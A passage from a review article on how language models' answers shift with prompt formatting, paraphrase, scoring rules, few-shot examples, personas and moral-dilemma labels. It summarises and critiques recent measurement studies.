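Chatterjee and colleagues computed the index for eight downloadable models. On multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt template had by far the largest effect, giving values between 0.81 and 1.67, while paraphrasing gave values below 0.2 for seven of the eight models. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of the models. Researchers can't compute the index for many commercial models because they need the probability that the model assigns to a given text. Chatterjee and colleagues also acknowledge that the index can be high when two responses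 mean the same thing in different words.

### The first large measurements

Sclar and colleagues measured how much formatting alone can change a model's results. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts for a task by varying features such as capital letters, separators, spaces and the numbering of options. One layout might introduce a text with "Passage:" and another with "PASSAGE" and a line break. The instruction, the few-shot examples and the questions stayed the same. They tested several models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten randomly chosen layouts for each task.

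The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. Later papers usually quote the maximum, a spread of 76 points for Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Trying more layouts can widen the spread but cannot narrow it, so Sclar and colleagues note that figures from ten layouts are lower bounds.

A layout that suited one model did not necessarily suit another, so changing the layout could reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% probability that the other would lead by at least two points under a different layout. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so each would have looked like a sound finding on its own.

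Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did the same for wording. They had GPT-3.5 generate paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks, checked them by hand, and kept roughly 200 per task. With some tasks that already had human paraphrases, the study covered 39 tasks, 20 models and about 6.5 million answers. To measure whether the paraphrases ranked the models alike, they used Kendall's W:

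W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of paraphrases, n is the number of models ranked under each paraphrase, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every paraphrase produces the same ranking, and it approaches 0 as the rankings become unrelated.

Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings of models under different paraphrases agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder tasks. The model T0pp came first under one paraphrase and ninth under another, but this example overstates the usual effect because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the pair of paraphrases that agreed least. Replacing the single word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average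 and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%.

### Right answers marked wrong

Both studies used a simple rule to decide whether an answer was right. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text on most tasks. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues took the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, rather than using the text it generated.

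Either rule can turn a harmless change of style into an apparent error. For example, if the correct option in a multiple-choice question is "B. Evaporation", a model might reply "B" under one prompt and "Evaporation, because the sun warms the water" under another. Both answers are right, but a script that accepts only the letter will mark the second one wrong, and the change will look like prompt sensitivity.

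Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" avoids having to read the reply, but it can record an answer the model would not have given. Suppose the second prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is". The token "The" might then have a probability of 97%, leaving 0.2% for "A" and 0.1% for "B". The rule records the answer as A, although the model would have gone on to write "The answer is B".

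In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from such rules. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and scored the results both in the traditional way and with a language model as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

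The scoring method sometimes made a large difference. When Hua and colleagues compared probabilities on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The article gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation; 1.7 would fit.) The ranking of the four downloadable models also varied less with the judge, and the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

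On a mathematics benchmark the judge made almost no difference, because the traditional script already treated equivalent expressions, such as a fraction written in two ways, as the same. The problem is therefore rigid rules, not automatic scoring in general. A judge model could make its own errors, but Hua and colleagues had people check 600 answers from each benchmark and found that they agreed closely with the judge.

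These results undermine the 76-point figure. Sclar and colleagues found even larger spreads when they matched the start of the reply against the expected answer, but this is also the kind of scoring rule that Hua and colleagues criticise. Nobody can tell from the published numbers how much of the 76 points came from LLaMA-2-13B and how much from the scoring. Hua and colleagues tested newer models, so their results do not show that LLaMA-2-13B would have been stable if a judge had scored its replies.

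Some sensitivity remains in these results. The human checkers found that a model was consistently right or consistently wrong under all twelve templates on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 73% overall. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of robustness, but the figures also mean that on about a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The average scores barely moved because gains and losses largely cancelled, as they did between prompts A and B. Stable averages are reassuring for a researcher who only needs a model's overall score, but much less so for one who cares about the answer to a particular question.

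For GPQA, the reported correlation in rankings rises from 0.15 to 0.90, but the second figure includes three commercial models that the first leaves out. Among the four models included in both figures, it rises to 0.50.

### Results from 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested stronger models, and their results seem to disagree at first. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects, from altering the questions in eight well-known benchmarks. Some alterations damaged the words, for instance with typing errors or extra spaces. Others padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. People and a judge model checked a sample of the alterations and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

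The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, for four of the eight models. Each figure is the largest drop that any alteration of that type caused, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
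| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six downloadable models and includes cases where just two adjacent models swapped places. For some alterations, such as splitting words, the rankings before and after still correlated at about 0.9. For quotation marks and blank lines, the correlation was about 0.65, so those rankings changed substantially.

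Romanou and colleagues also calculated what share of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the alterations and not from some questions being harder than others:

Var(Y) = (variance between questions) + (average variance within a question)

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance within questions was about half of the total for most downloadable models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. This share can be much larger than the rate at which correctness changes between versions of a question. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a quarter of its variance falls within questions, two randomly chosen versions of the same question will differ in correctness only about 4.5% of the time. The shares are also upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and could not subtract the noise floor.

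Ku's LSAT study found almost no effect of prompts on strong models. Of the three prompts compared, the first only asked for the answer, the second cast the model as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method for working through the options, and the third required a single letter and nothing else. On the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. A lack of significant differences would be weak evidence of stability, since a small study can miss a real effect, so Ku also used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference of more than two points. They did in every comparison for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 but in none for the two small models, so whether those models are stable remains open.

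In their clinical study, Restrepo and colleagues found that stability across prompts depended on the model and the setting. They asked eight models that can process images whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was abnormal. The four prompts contained the same information in different styles: a plain question, a set of instructions for an assistant, a formal request for a consultation and a checklist.

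In an experiment that added irrelevant old reports to the patient's record, Fleiss' kappa across the four prompts was 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.95 for GPT-5. In another, which paired some X-rays with the wrong patient's report, the values were 0.76 and 0.75. If a model calls half the images abnormal, a kappa of 0.95 means that two prompts give different answers for about 3% of patients, and 0.75 means about 12%. The weakest model, Janus-Pro, had a kappa of 0.05 in the second experiment, so its answers under different prompts agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The two experiments used slightly different templates, so the conflicting reports may not explain the whole difference between them. GPT-5 also ran at its default temperature, so some of its disagreement may come from random sampling.

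All three studies tested GPT-5, which makes it easier to see why their results differ. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers changed. Ku varied the instructions around the question but not the question itself, while the largest drops for commercial models in *Brittlebench* came from damage to the question. Typing errors are a fair test for a product that the public will use, but they are little help in predicting how results would differ between two researchers who each write a careful prompt for the same experiment. Paraphrasing is closer to that situation, and it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points.

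GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing in *Brittlebench*, which is harder to reconcile with the LSAT result. It used minimal reasoning in *Brittlebench* and its normal reasoning on the LSAT, so reasoning may make it less sensitive to wording. But the evidence for this is weak. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from damaged words fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

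The difficulty of the task probably matters as well. A model that gets 98% of questions right is likely to be nearly certain of most of its answers, so a small change in the prompt's wording will not alter them. X-rays with contradictory reports leave more room for doubt, as did GPQA questions for Gemma-2.

*Brittlebench* and Ku also score differently. *Brittlebench* reports the worst alteration of each type from single runs, which exaggerates the typical effect, while Ku compared whole conditions. *Brittlebench* asks for the letter of the answer, so some points could have been lost on correct replies in the wrong form. Ku used a parser to extract the chosen letter when the prompt left the form of the reply open.

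For strong models on tasks that are easy for them, a sensible change of wording often moves the average score by less than a point. Larger effects occur on harder or ambiguous items, in weaker models, and when the text is damaged. None of the three studies included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Repeatable answers that depend on the prompt

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested whether getting the same answer each time a prompt is repeated means that the result is robust. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received a table of statistics on 127 genes and had to select the 20 most likely to differ in activity between two kinds of tissue. At temperature zero, each model's selection was identical in all ten runs.

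Riasat then compared the genes each model selected under two similar prompts, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For Claude the index was 1.00, so the lists were identical. For ChatGPT it was 0.74, with 17 of the 20 genes the same. For Gemini it was 0.08, with 3 of the 20 the same. The noise floor was near zero, so the change of prompt must account for almost all of the difference, and this effect could not be seen in the ten identical runs.

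Gemini did not necessarily make a mistake. Riasat describes the two prompts as semantically equivalent, but prints both in full, and they ask for different things. One tells the model to use "both effect size" and statistical evidence. The other tells it to go "PRIMARILY by effect size" and to use the statistical evidence only to break ties. A model that followed both instructions carefully could well return two different lists, and Claude's identical lists may mean that it ignored the change. Claude's results elsewhere in the study give some reason to suspect this. When Riasat asked it for a ranked list in another task, in every run it returned 20 gene names that were not in the table.

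## Why equivalent wordings, examples and placements change the answer

Researchers have proposed several explanations for prompt sensitivity. Most are compatible because they concern different steps between the prompt and the answer. Interventions inside small models support some of them, but the evidence for others is little more than correlation.

### Near-ties

A model's preference for one answer over another is a matter of degree, and a convenient measure of it is the log-odds:

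log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the probability of the answer. The log-odds are zero when p is 50% and positive when it is higher. Suppose a rewording lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 0.5. If the probability of "yes" was 55%, its log-odds fall from 0.20 to −0.30 and the probability falls to 43%, so "no" becomes the more likely answer. If the probability was 98%, the log-odds fall from 3.89 to 3.39 and the probability falls only to 97%.

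| Probability of "yes" at first | After a fall of 0.5 in log-odds | After a fall of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 14% |
| 70% | 59% | 24% |
| 90% | 85% | 55% |
| 98% | 97% | 87% |

Near-ties would help to explain why rewording had larger effects on the contradictory X-ray reports than on easy questions.

In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested how labelled examples in the prompt affect decision models, which read a text and assign a probability to each option on a list. The examples came from a collection in which 30% of the labels were wrong but plausible. Adding them lowered the accuracy of one such model, TypeSafe's Jev, by 15.5 points on items where its top option had a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 without examples, and by 5.3 points on items where that probability had been higher.

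Some changes are too large for near-ties to explain. When Himmelreich described the trolley scenario instead of naming it, GPT-4o's rate of yes answers rose from 14% to 100%. A rate of 14% corresponds to log-odds of −1.8. A hundred yes answers in a hundred runs could come from a true rate as low as about 97%, or log-odds of 3.5. The new wording therefore raised the log-odds by at least 5, ten times the change in the example above.

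### The model as a function

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function and ask how far its output can move when the prompt changes slightly. Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, or vector, which every layer of the network transforms in turn. The vector at the last position of the prompt is the hidden state from which the model computes the probabilities for the next token. The account uses these terms:

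- h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states, at some layer, for a prompt and a reworded version of it.
- Δh is the difference h₁ − h₀.
- π(y | h) is the probability of the token y given the hidden state h. In the main experiments, y is the correct answer.
- ∇ log π(y | h₀) is the gradient, a vector that gives, for each number in h₀, how fast the log-probability of y would change if that number increased a little.

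A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point where its value and slope are known. The first-order version uses only the slope:

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · Δh

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of such a sum cannot exceed the product of the vectors' lengths, so, to the same approximation,

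|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the two prompts must give the answer nearly the same probability. This happens only if the two hidden states are close together or the output changes little with the hidden state.

Liu and Chu computed both factors for eleven downloadable models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of the two factors still rose. In the image classifier ResNet, by contrast, the hidden states for pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together over most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models do not cluster equivalent prompts, so nothing keeps the answers to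 those prompts similar.

They also found that typing errors moved the hidden state of Qwen1.5-4B furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. They argue that this is because a typing error breaks a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. This fits the *Brittlebench* results, in which Claude Opus 4.5 lost far more accuracy from damaged words than from paraphrases.

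The inequality only partly explains why the answer changes, because it limits the size of a change without showing that one will occur. If the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and Δh is (4, −3), their lengths are 0.5 and 5, so the bound is 2.5, but the change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. A Δh of (3, 4) has the same length and produces the full 2.5. The change depends on both the size and the direction of Δh, but the bound ignores direction.

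The comparison with ResNet is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to a length of one, and two such vectors can be at most 2 apart. The distance of 70 between the language model's vectors means Liu and Chu did not scale them in the same way. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distances between them even if their directions stayed the same. A first-order approximation is also least reliable when the difference is large.

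In a further experiment, Liu and Chu forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden state, though there is hardly any other route it could take. The account describes how a difference in wording can grow inside a model, but it does not explain why one wording favours "yes" and another "no".

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question. For two words a and b, the contribution of the pair is

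I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds when the model sees only those words and a mask covers the rest. In "He is a green hand", the pair "green" and "hand" makes a contribution that neither word makes alone, because together they mean a beginner. Added up over all combinations, the contributions equal the model's actual log-odds.

Qin and colleagues then made trivial changes to the prompt template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". When the model's answer changed, about half of the important contributions switched between favouring and opposing the correct answer, and fewer than 7% kept roughly the same value. Even when the answer stayed the same, most contributions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. Across 50 downloadable models, contributions were more stable in larger models, in instruction-trained models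 and when the prompt included few-shot examples.

The contributions would add up to the output for any function, so the exact match is not evidence that models reason this way. Sentences with masked words are also unlike anything in normal use. Still, the result suggests how changing the capitalization could flip one answer and leave another unchanged. The log-odds are a sum of many terms that shift in both directions, and the shifts usually, but not always, cancel out.

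### Preferences for particular answer words

Part of a model's preference for an answer does not depend on the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues measured this in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) by putting "N/A" where the question would normally go. The model still favoured some answers, especially those that appeared near the end of the prompt or were common in its training text. When the researchers adjusted the probabilities so that every answer was equally likely with "N/A", accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points.

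The log-odds of an answer can therefore be thought of as the sum of two parts, one from the question and one from the wording around it. If the question gives the model little information, the wording may determine the answer. This explanation is among the better supported ones because correcting for the preference improved GPT-3's results, although GPT-3 is an old model and was not trained as a chatbot.

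A related problem arises when researchers score each option by the probability of its exact text. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that different words for the same thing then compete with each other. Suppose the options are "computer" and "phone", and the model gives "phone" a probability of 35%, "PC" 30% and "computer" 25%. "Phone" wins, although the two words for a computer total 55%. A prompt that lists the options will probably move the 30% from "PC" to "computer" and reverse the result, even though the total probability for each object stays the same.

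Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing each option's probability by its probability in the general context of the task, before the particular question. An option that is likely whatever the question then gets less credit. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the amount of competition:

SFC = Σ [ P(G | x) − P(ℓ | x) ]

The sum is over the options. For each one, P(ℓ | x) is the probability of the option's exact text given the prompt x, and P(G | x) is the combined probability of that text and all its synonyms. According to the paper, competition cannot change the winner when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the example, 40% lies outside the options and the gap is only 10 points, so competition can change the winner. If the model gave "computer" 60% and "phone" 35%,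 only 5% would lie outside and the gap would be 25 points, so "computer" would win however that 5% was divided among synonyms.

Competition of this kind disappears when a judge model scores written answers, as in the study by Hua and colleagues.

### Familiar phrasings

In the text used to train language models, some phrasings are much more common than others that mean the same thing. Training adjusts the model slightly each time a phrasing occurs, so the model is trained more on continuing the common ones. If this affects the quality of its answers, a rare paraphrase should produce worse results than a common one with the same meaning.

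*Adam's Law* (2026) reports such a pattern in translation. When it divides the material into bands, the more frequent phrasings produce better translations in every band but one, which contains only 21 samples. It also reports a correlation of 1.0 between frequency and translation quality for several languages. A perfect correlation is implausible for individual sentences, so it was presumably calculated from the averages of a few groups.

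Rare phrasings might also do worse because they tend to occur in harder sentences. *Adam's Law* partly answers this objection, finding only a very weak relation between a text's frequency and its complexity. But familiar wording may improve the quality of an answer, such as a translation, without favouring either side of a moral question. There is little evidence so far that familiarity explains why a verdict changes.

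### What the wording implies about the task

Someone who hears "Can you pass the salt?" passes the salt instead of answering "yes". They infer what the speaker wants from the words and their setting, which linguists call pragmatics. Language models have learned from documents in which wording and setting go together: exam questions are followed by short answers, and pleas on advice forums by sympathetic discussion. A model that predicts a fitting continuation will respond to such cues. Two wordings with the same literal meaning could therefore reasonably get different answers, because they suggest different tasks, speakers or settings.

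This account can explain large shifts as well as small ones. The log-odds of "yes" could be far lower if "Should I pull the lever?" reads as a request for advice than if it reads as a philosophy exercise.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, the same material with different instructions. In one experiment, the models decided whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The prompts emphasised support, incompatibility or missing information. To see whether each emphasis moved the answers in its own direction, the researchers compared, for instance, the share of "contradiction" answers under the prompt that emphasised incompatibility with the share under a neutral one. They report measurable changes in the models' judgements and, in further experiments,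 changes in which evidence the models chose and how well it supported their answers.

These prompts openly hint at what to look for, so the experiment shows that models follow hints. That is a weaker result than showing that they find hints in wordings meant to be equivalent. Riasat acknowledges that the same doubt applies to the two gene-selection prompts from the last section.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found heads whose output, translated back into words, names the task. For the prompt "The antonym of push is", two such heads produced words like "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the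 task or gave examples of it.

The model's accuracy at producing antonyms could differ by a factor of four between prompts, and the activity of these heads partly explained such differences. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and did so more strongly. Yang and colleagues then took the heads' average activity under successful prompts, amplified it and inserted it into runs with prompts that had failed. Some of these prompts then produced the right answer. This intervention shows that a weak signal about the task can cause a failure, which a correlation alone could not show.

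A prompt can also suggest the wrong task. One of their prompts, "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", is meant to elicit the maker of the last product. But North Korea is both a country and the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for "producer" and strengthened those for "country".

Depending on the task, activating these heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance. All seventeen of the main tasks have simple names, such as "antonym" or "capital city", and nobody yet knows whether anything similar happens when a model decides whether an act is wrong.

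If the pragmatic account is right, wording that carries no information about the task should have little effect. Bodner's results are consistent with this. Five personas changed accuracy on Jev by an average of 0.3 points, and five polite openings changed it by an average of 0.1. A line in capitals telling the model to think carefully made about as little difference. By contrast, adding a one-line description of each option raised accuracy by 25 points when the options were tools with invented names such as "Mossgate Queue". Bodner also cites earlier work in which rewording the rule for prioritising support tickets changed Jev's results by 24 points.

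A prompt's layout may matter less than the statements in it, although the evidence is thin. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 turn verbal theories into small programs. The models received the same statements either as connected prose or under headings such as "HOLD FIXED" and "INTERVENE". The headings were supposed to make the two models' programs behave more alike, but they did not do so by the criteria Panossian had registered in advance. One measure of similarity did improve, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the method of analysis. The study compared the two models with each other, so the headings could have changed both programs without making them more alike.

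A prompt may also suggest that the model is being tested. A famous dilemma with a demand for "Yes or No" looks more like an exam question than a message from someone who faces the choice, and a model might answer the two differently. None of the experiments in this section tests for this separately, which would require keeping the question the same and varying only the signs that it is a test.

### Few-shot examples: selection, order and labels

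The early experiments on few-shot examples, from 2021 and 2022, used models such as GPT-3. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the examples alone could change accuracy by tens of percentage points. They attributed this to biases they had measured by giving the model "N/A" as input. The model tended to give the answer that was most frequent among the examples and the one that came last.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that some orders of the same examples produced nearly the best results then known, while others did little better than guessing. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and performance barely fell. Performance depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and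 the answer format. This suggests that examples mostly help a model identify a task it can already do.

Later work has qualified each of these findings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of reordering examples with that of choosing different ones. For each task they drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions for all hundred combinations. Let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy with set i in order j. Then

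- order sensitivity is the standard deviation of aᵢⱼ over the orders j, averaged over the sets
- selection sensitivity is the standard deviation of aᵢⱼ over the sets i, averaged over the orders

Averaged over all models and tasks, order sensitivity was 2.0 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.3. Contrary to the usual assumption, the order of the examples mattered almost as much as which ones were chosen. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about 6 points. That is far less than the swings in GPT-3 but enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

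The effect persists in newer models. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, had an order sensitivity of 2.3 points, higher than its selection sensitivity of 2.0. Li and colleagues did not subtract ordinary variation between runs from these figures, so it may account for part of the 2.3 points. They did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

No single order of few-shot examples is best for every test. Li and colleagues found a good order by trying up to 128 on a separate set of questions, and it did nearly as well on new questions from the same source. When they used the best order from one mathematics test on another, it did no better than a random order. If a paper prints its few-shot examples without their order, readers therefore cannot work out the order from general principles.

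The finding about random labels also has limits. Bodner chose examples that closely resembled the text to be classified, as is common in commercial systems. Without examples, Jev gave a wrong category a probability of 68% for one question in a banking set. With three similar, correctly labelled examples, it gave the right category a probability of 99%. With the same three texts under wrong labels, it gave a different wrong category a probability of 82%.

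To separate the effects, Bodner took 1,057 items that each came with three correct examples and changed one or more of the examples in three ways:

1. Deleting them cost the least accuracy.
2. Giving them different wrong labels cost 13.1 points more than deleting them.
3. Giving them all the same wrong label cost a further 13.2 points.

The difference between deleting examples and relabelling them shows that the model was using the labels, not just lacking the information in the deleted examples. The last step shows, in a recent model, the preference for the most frequent label that Zhao and colleagues had described, so the balance of labels matters even when every example is labelled wrongly.

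Min and colleagues probably saw so little harm because their examples did not especially resemble the question. When an example is almost identical to the question, copying its label is a good strategy, so a wrong label does real damage. Even in Bodner's experiments, however, much of the benefit of examples did not depend on close resemblance. Similar examples raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points, and random texts with the same set of labels did only 1.8 points worse. This fits Min and colleagues' account, because the random texts still showed the model which labels were likely.

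Bodner also tried to predict these effects with an additive formula. It takes the log-probability that the model gives each option without examples and adds an amount for every example with that option's label, giving more weight to similar examples. The formula predicted the direction of all three main effects. It predicted a loss of 11.7 points from deleting the last correct example, close to the observed 10.1. But it predicted a loss of only 6.7 points when all the examples carry the same wrong label, and the observed loss was 13.2. Repeated labels evidently reinforce each other, which an additive formula doesn't account for.

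The position of the examples also mattered. When the wrong labels all agreed, the extra harm to Jev was 13.2 points if the examples were inside the option descriptions and 6.8 points if they were in a separate block after the instruction. Correct examples helped about equally in either place. Of six other decision models, three showed the same pattern and two showed the opposite, so these results don't support a general rule about placement.

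### System messages and personas

A system message takes priority over a user message because of how the model was trained, not because of anything in the basic computation. Developers train chat models on conversations in which the system message sets rules and the replies obey them, even when the user asks for something else. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, describe how OpenAI trained a model to follow the system message when the two conflict. The weight a model gives the system message depends on its training, so moving a sentence between the system and user messages can have different effects in different models.

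Researchers often use the system message to assign a persona, hoping that an "expert" will answer better. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LEVANTE-bench* while preparing to compare models with children on cognitive tasks. In one task, the model sees a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing and has to choose the image that completes the pattern. On this task, an expert persona raised the accuracy of the model InternVL 8B from 44.3% to 57.0% but lowered that of the smaller InternVL 2B from 38.0% to 17.7%.

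The persona may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt that reached 57.0% also had a more structured layout for the question than the baseline prompt. The percentages fit a set of only 79 questions, which would make the gain ten questions and the loss sixteen. The smaller model's 17.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its replies may have contained no readable answer. Tan and colleagues found that other elaborate instructions had this effect on small models, which reached the length limit before giving an answer. They chose a minimal prompt for their main comparison.

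A persona can lower a score without making a model worse at the task. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) gave GPT-5-mini science questions after a sentence that cast it as drunk or on a drug. A system message told the model to include a line with the letter of its answer. The ordinary prompt produced 45 correct answers out of 100, and the "alcohol" prompt produced 10. But the number of replies without a letter rose from 21 to 60, and the scoring script marked all of those replies wrong.

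Among the replies with a letter, 57% were right under the ordinary prompt and 25% under the alcohol prompt. Missing letters therefore explain much of the fall in accuracy but probably not all of it, though the questions answered with a letter may have been harder in one condition than in the other. A limit of 300 tokens per reply probably cut off some answers. The persona sentence was in the user message and the format rule was in the system message, so training the model to favour the system message did not ensure that it followed the rule.

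Some instructions in the system message make no clear difference. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse data from published studies. The model received each study's main claim, the article and the data, then wrote and ran its own statistical code. One condition used a neutral system message. The second added an instruction to expect the claim to hold up, and the third added an instruction to approach the claim as a sceptical reviewer.

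| System message | Same conclusion as the original study | Effect size close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 24% |
| Confirmatory | 82% | 24% |
| Critical | 77% | 28% |

"Close" means within 0.05 on Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size. The main analysis covered 169 studies, so the five-point gap between the confirmatory and critical conditions is about eight studies. The gap is in the direction the instructions would suggest, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. Each conclusion was also a majority vote over five runs, which would hide changes in a single run.

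The instructions may have had so little influence because of the task. Claude had to run code on real data, and the output limited what it could reasonably conclude. A single sentence about attitude was a small part of what it had read by then. A short moral question gives a model no data to check, so it has little to go on except the wording of the prompt.

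## Moral judgements and the form of the answer: labels, order, yes and no

When a change of prompt alters a model's answer to an exam question, the researcher can check the answers against a key and treat any wrong one as an error. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, and the model's answer is itself the finding, so a change from yes to no changes the finding. Averaging over several prompts helps only partly, because the average depends on which prompts the researcher chose and can't be checked against a correct value.

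Researchers can still test for consistency. A model contradicts itself if it says yes both when asked whether it approves of an act and when asked whether it opposes the act, whatever the right answer is. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues used a related check in an early survey, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), which put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models, with three forms of question and both orders of the options. Most models chose the commonsense option when one option was clearly wrong and were uncertain in ambiguous cases. Some models' answers depended on the form of the question even in clear cases.

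### "Case 1" and "(A)"

In the Moral Machine experiment, members of the public decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put similar scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. In each scenario, the model had to choose between two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". For features such as age, Takemoto calculated how much more likely the model was to spare one kind of person than the other. Most of the models appeared to share the human preferences for sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

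Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 50,000 scenarios and got virtually the same results. They then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" and changed nothing else. The model almost always chose (B) or declined to choose, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

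A model that always chooses (B) is ignoring who lives and who dies, so the analysis should have found no preferences. Oh and Demberg traced the problem to the code that generated the scenarios. When the two groups differed in size, Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. There were similar imbalances in the scenarios that compared old with young, men with women, and pets with people. A model that always picked the first case would therefore spare the larger group 75% of the time, and one that always picked the second would spare it 25% of the time. In the analysis, these two models would appear to have strong and opposite moral preferences.

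The imbalance explains the results with letters better than those with the original "Case" labels, where Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. If those choices did not depend on the content, the imbalance would create an apparent preference of only about 3 percentage points for the larger group. Any bigger preference must have another source, or the model must have favoured Case 1 more strongly in some scenarios than in others.

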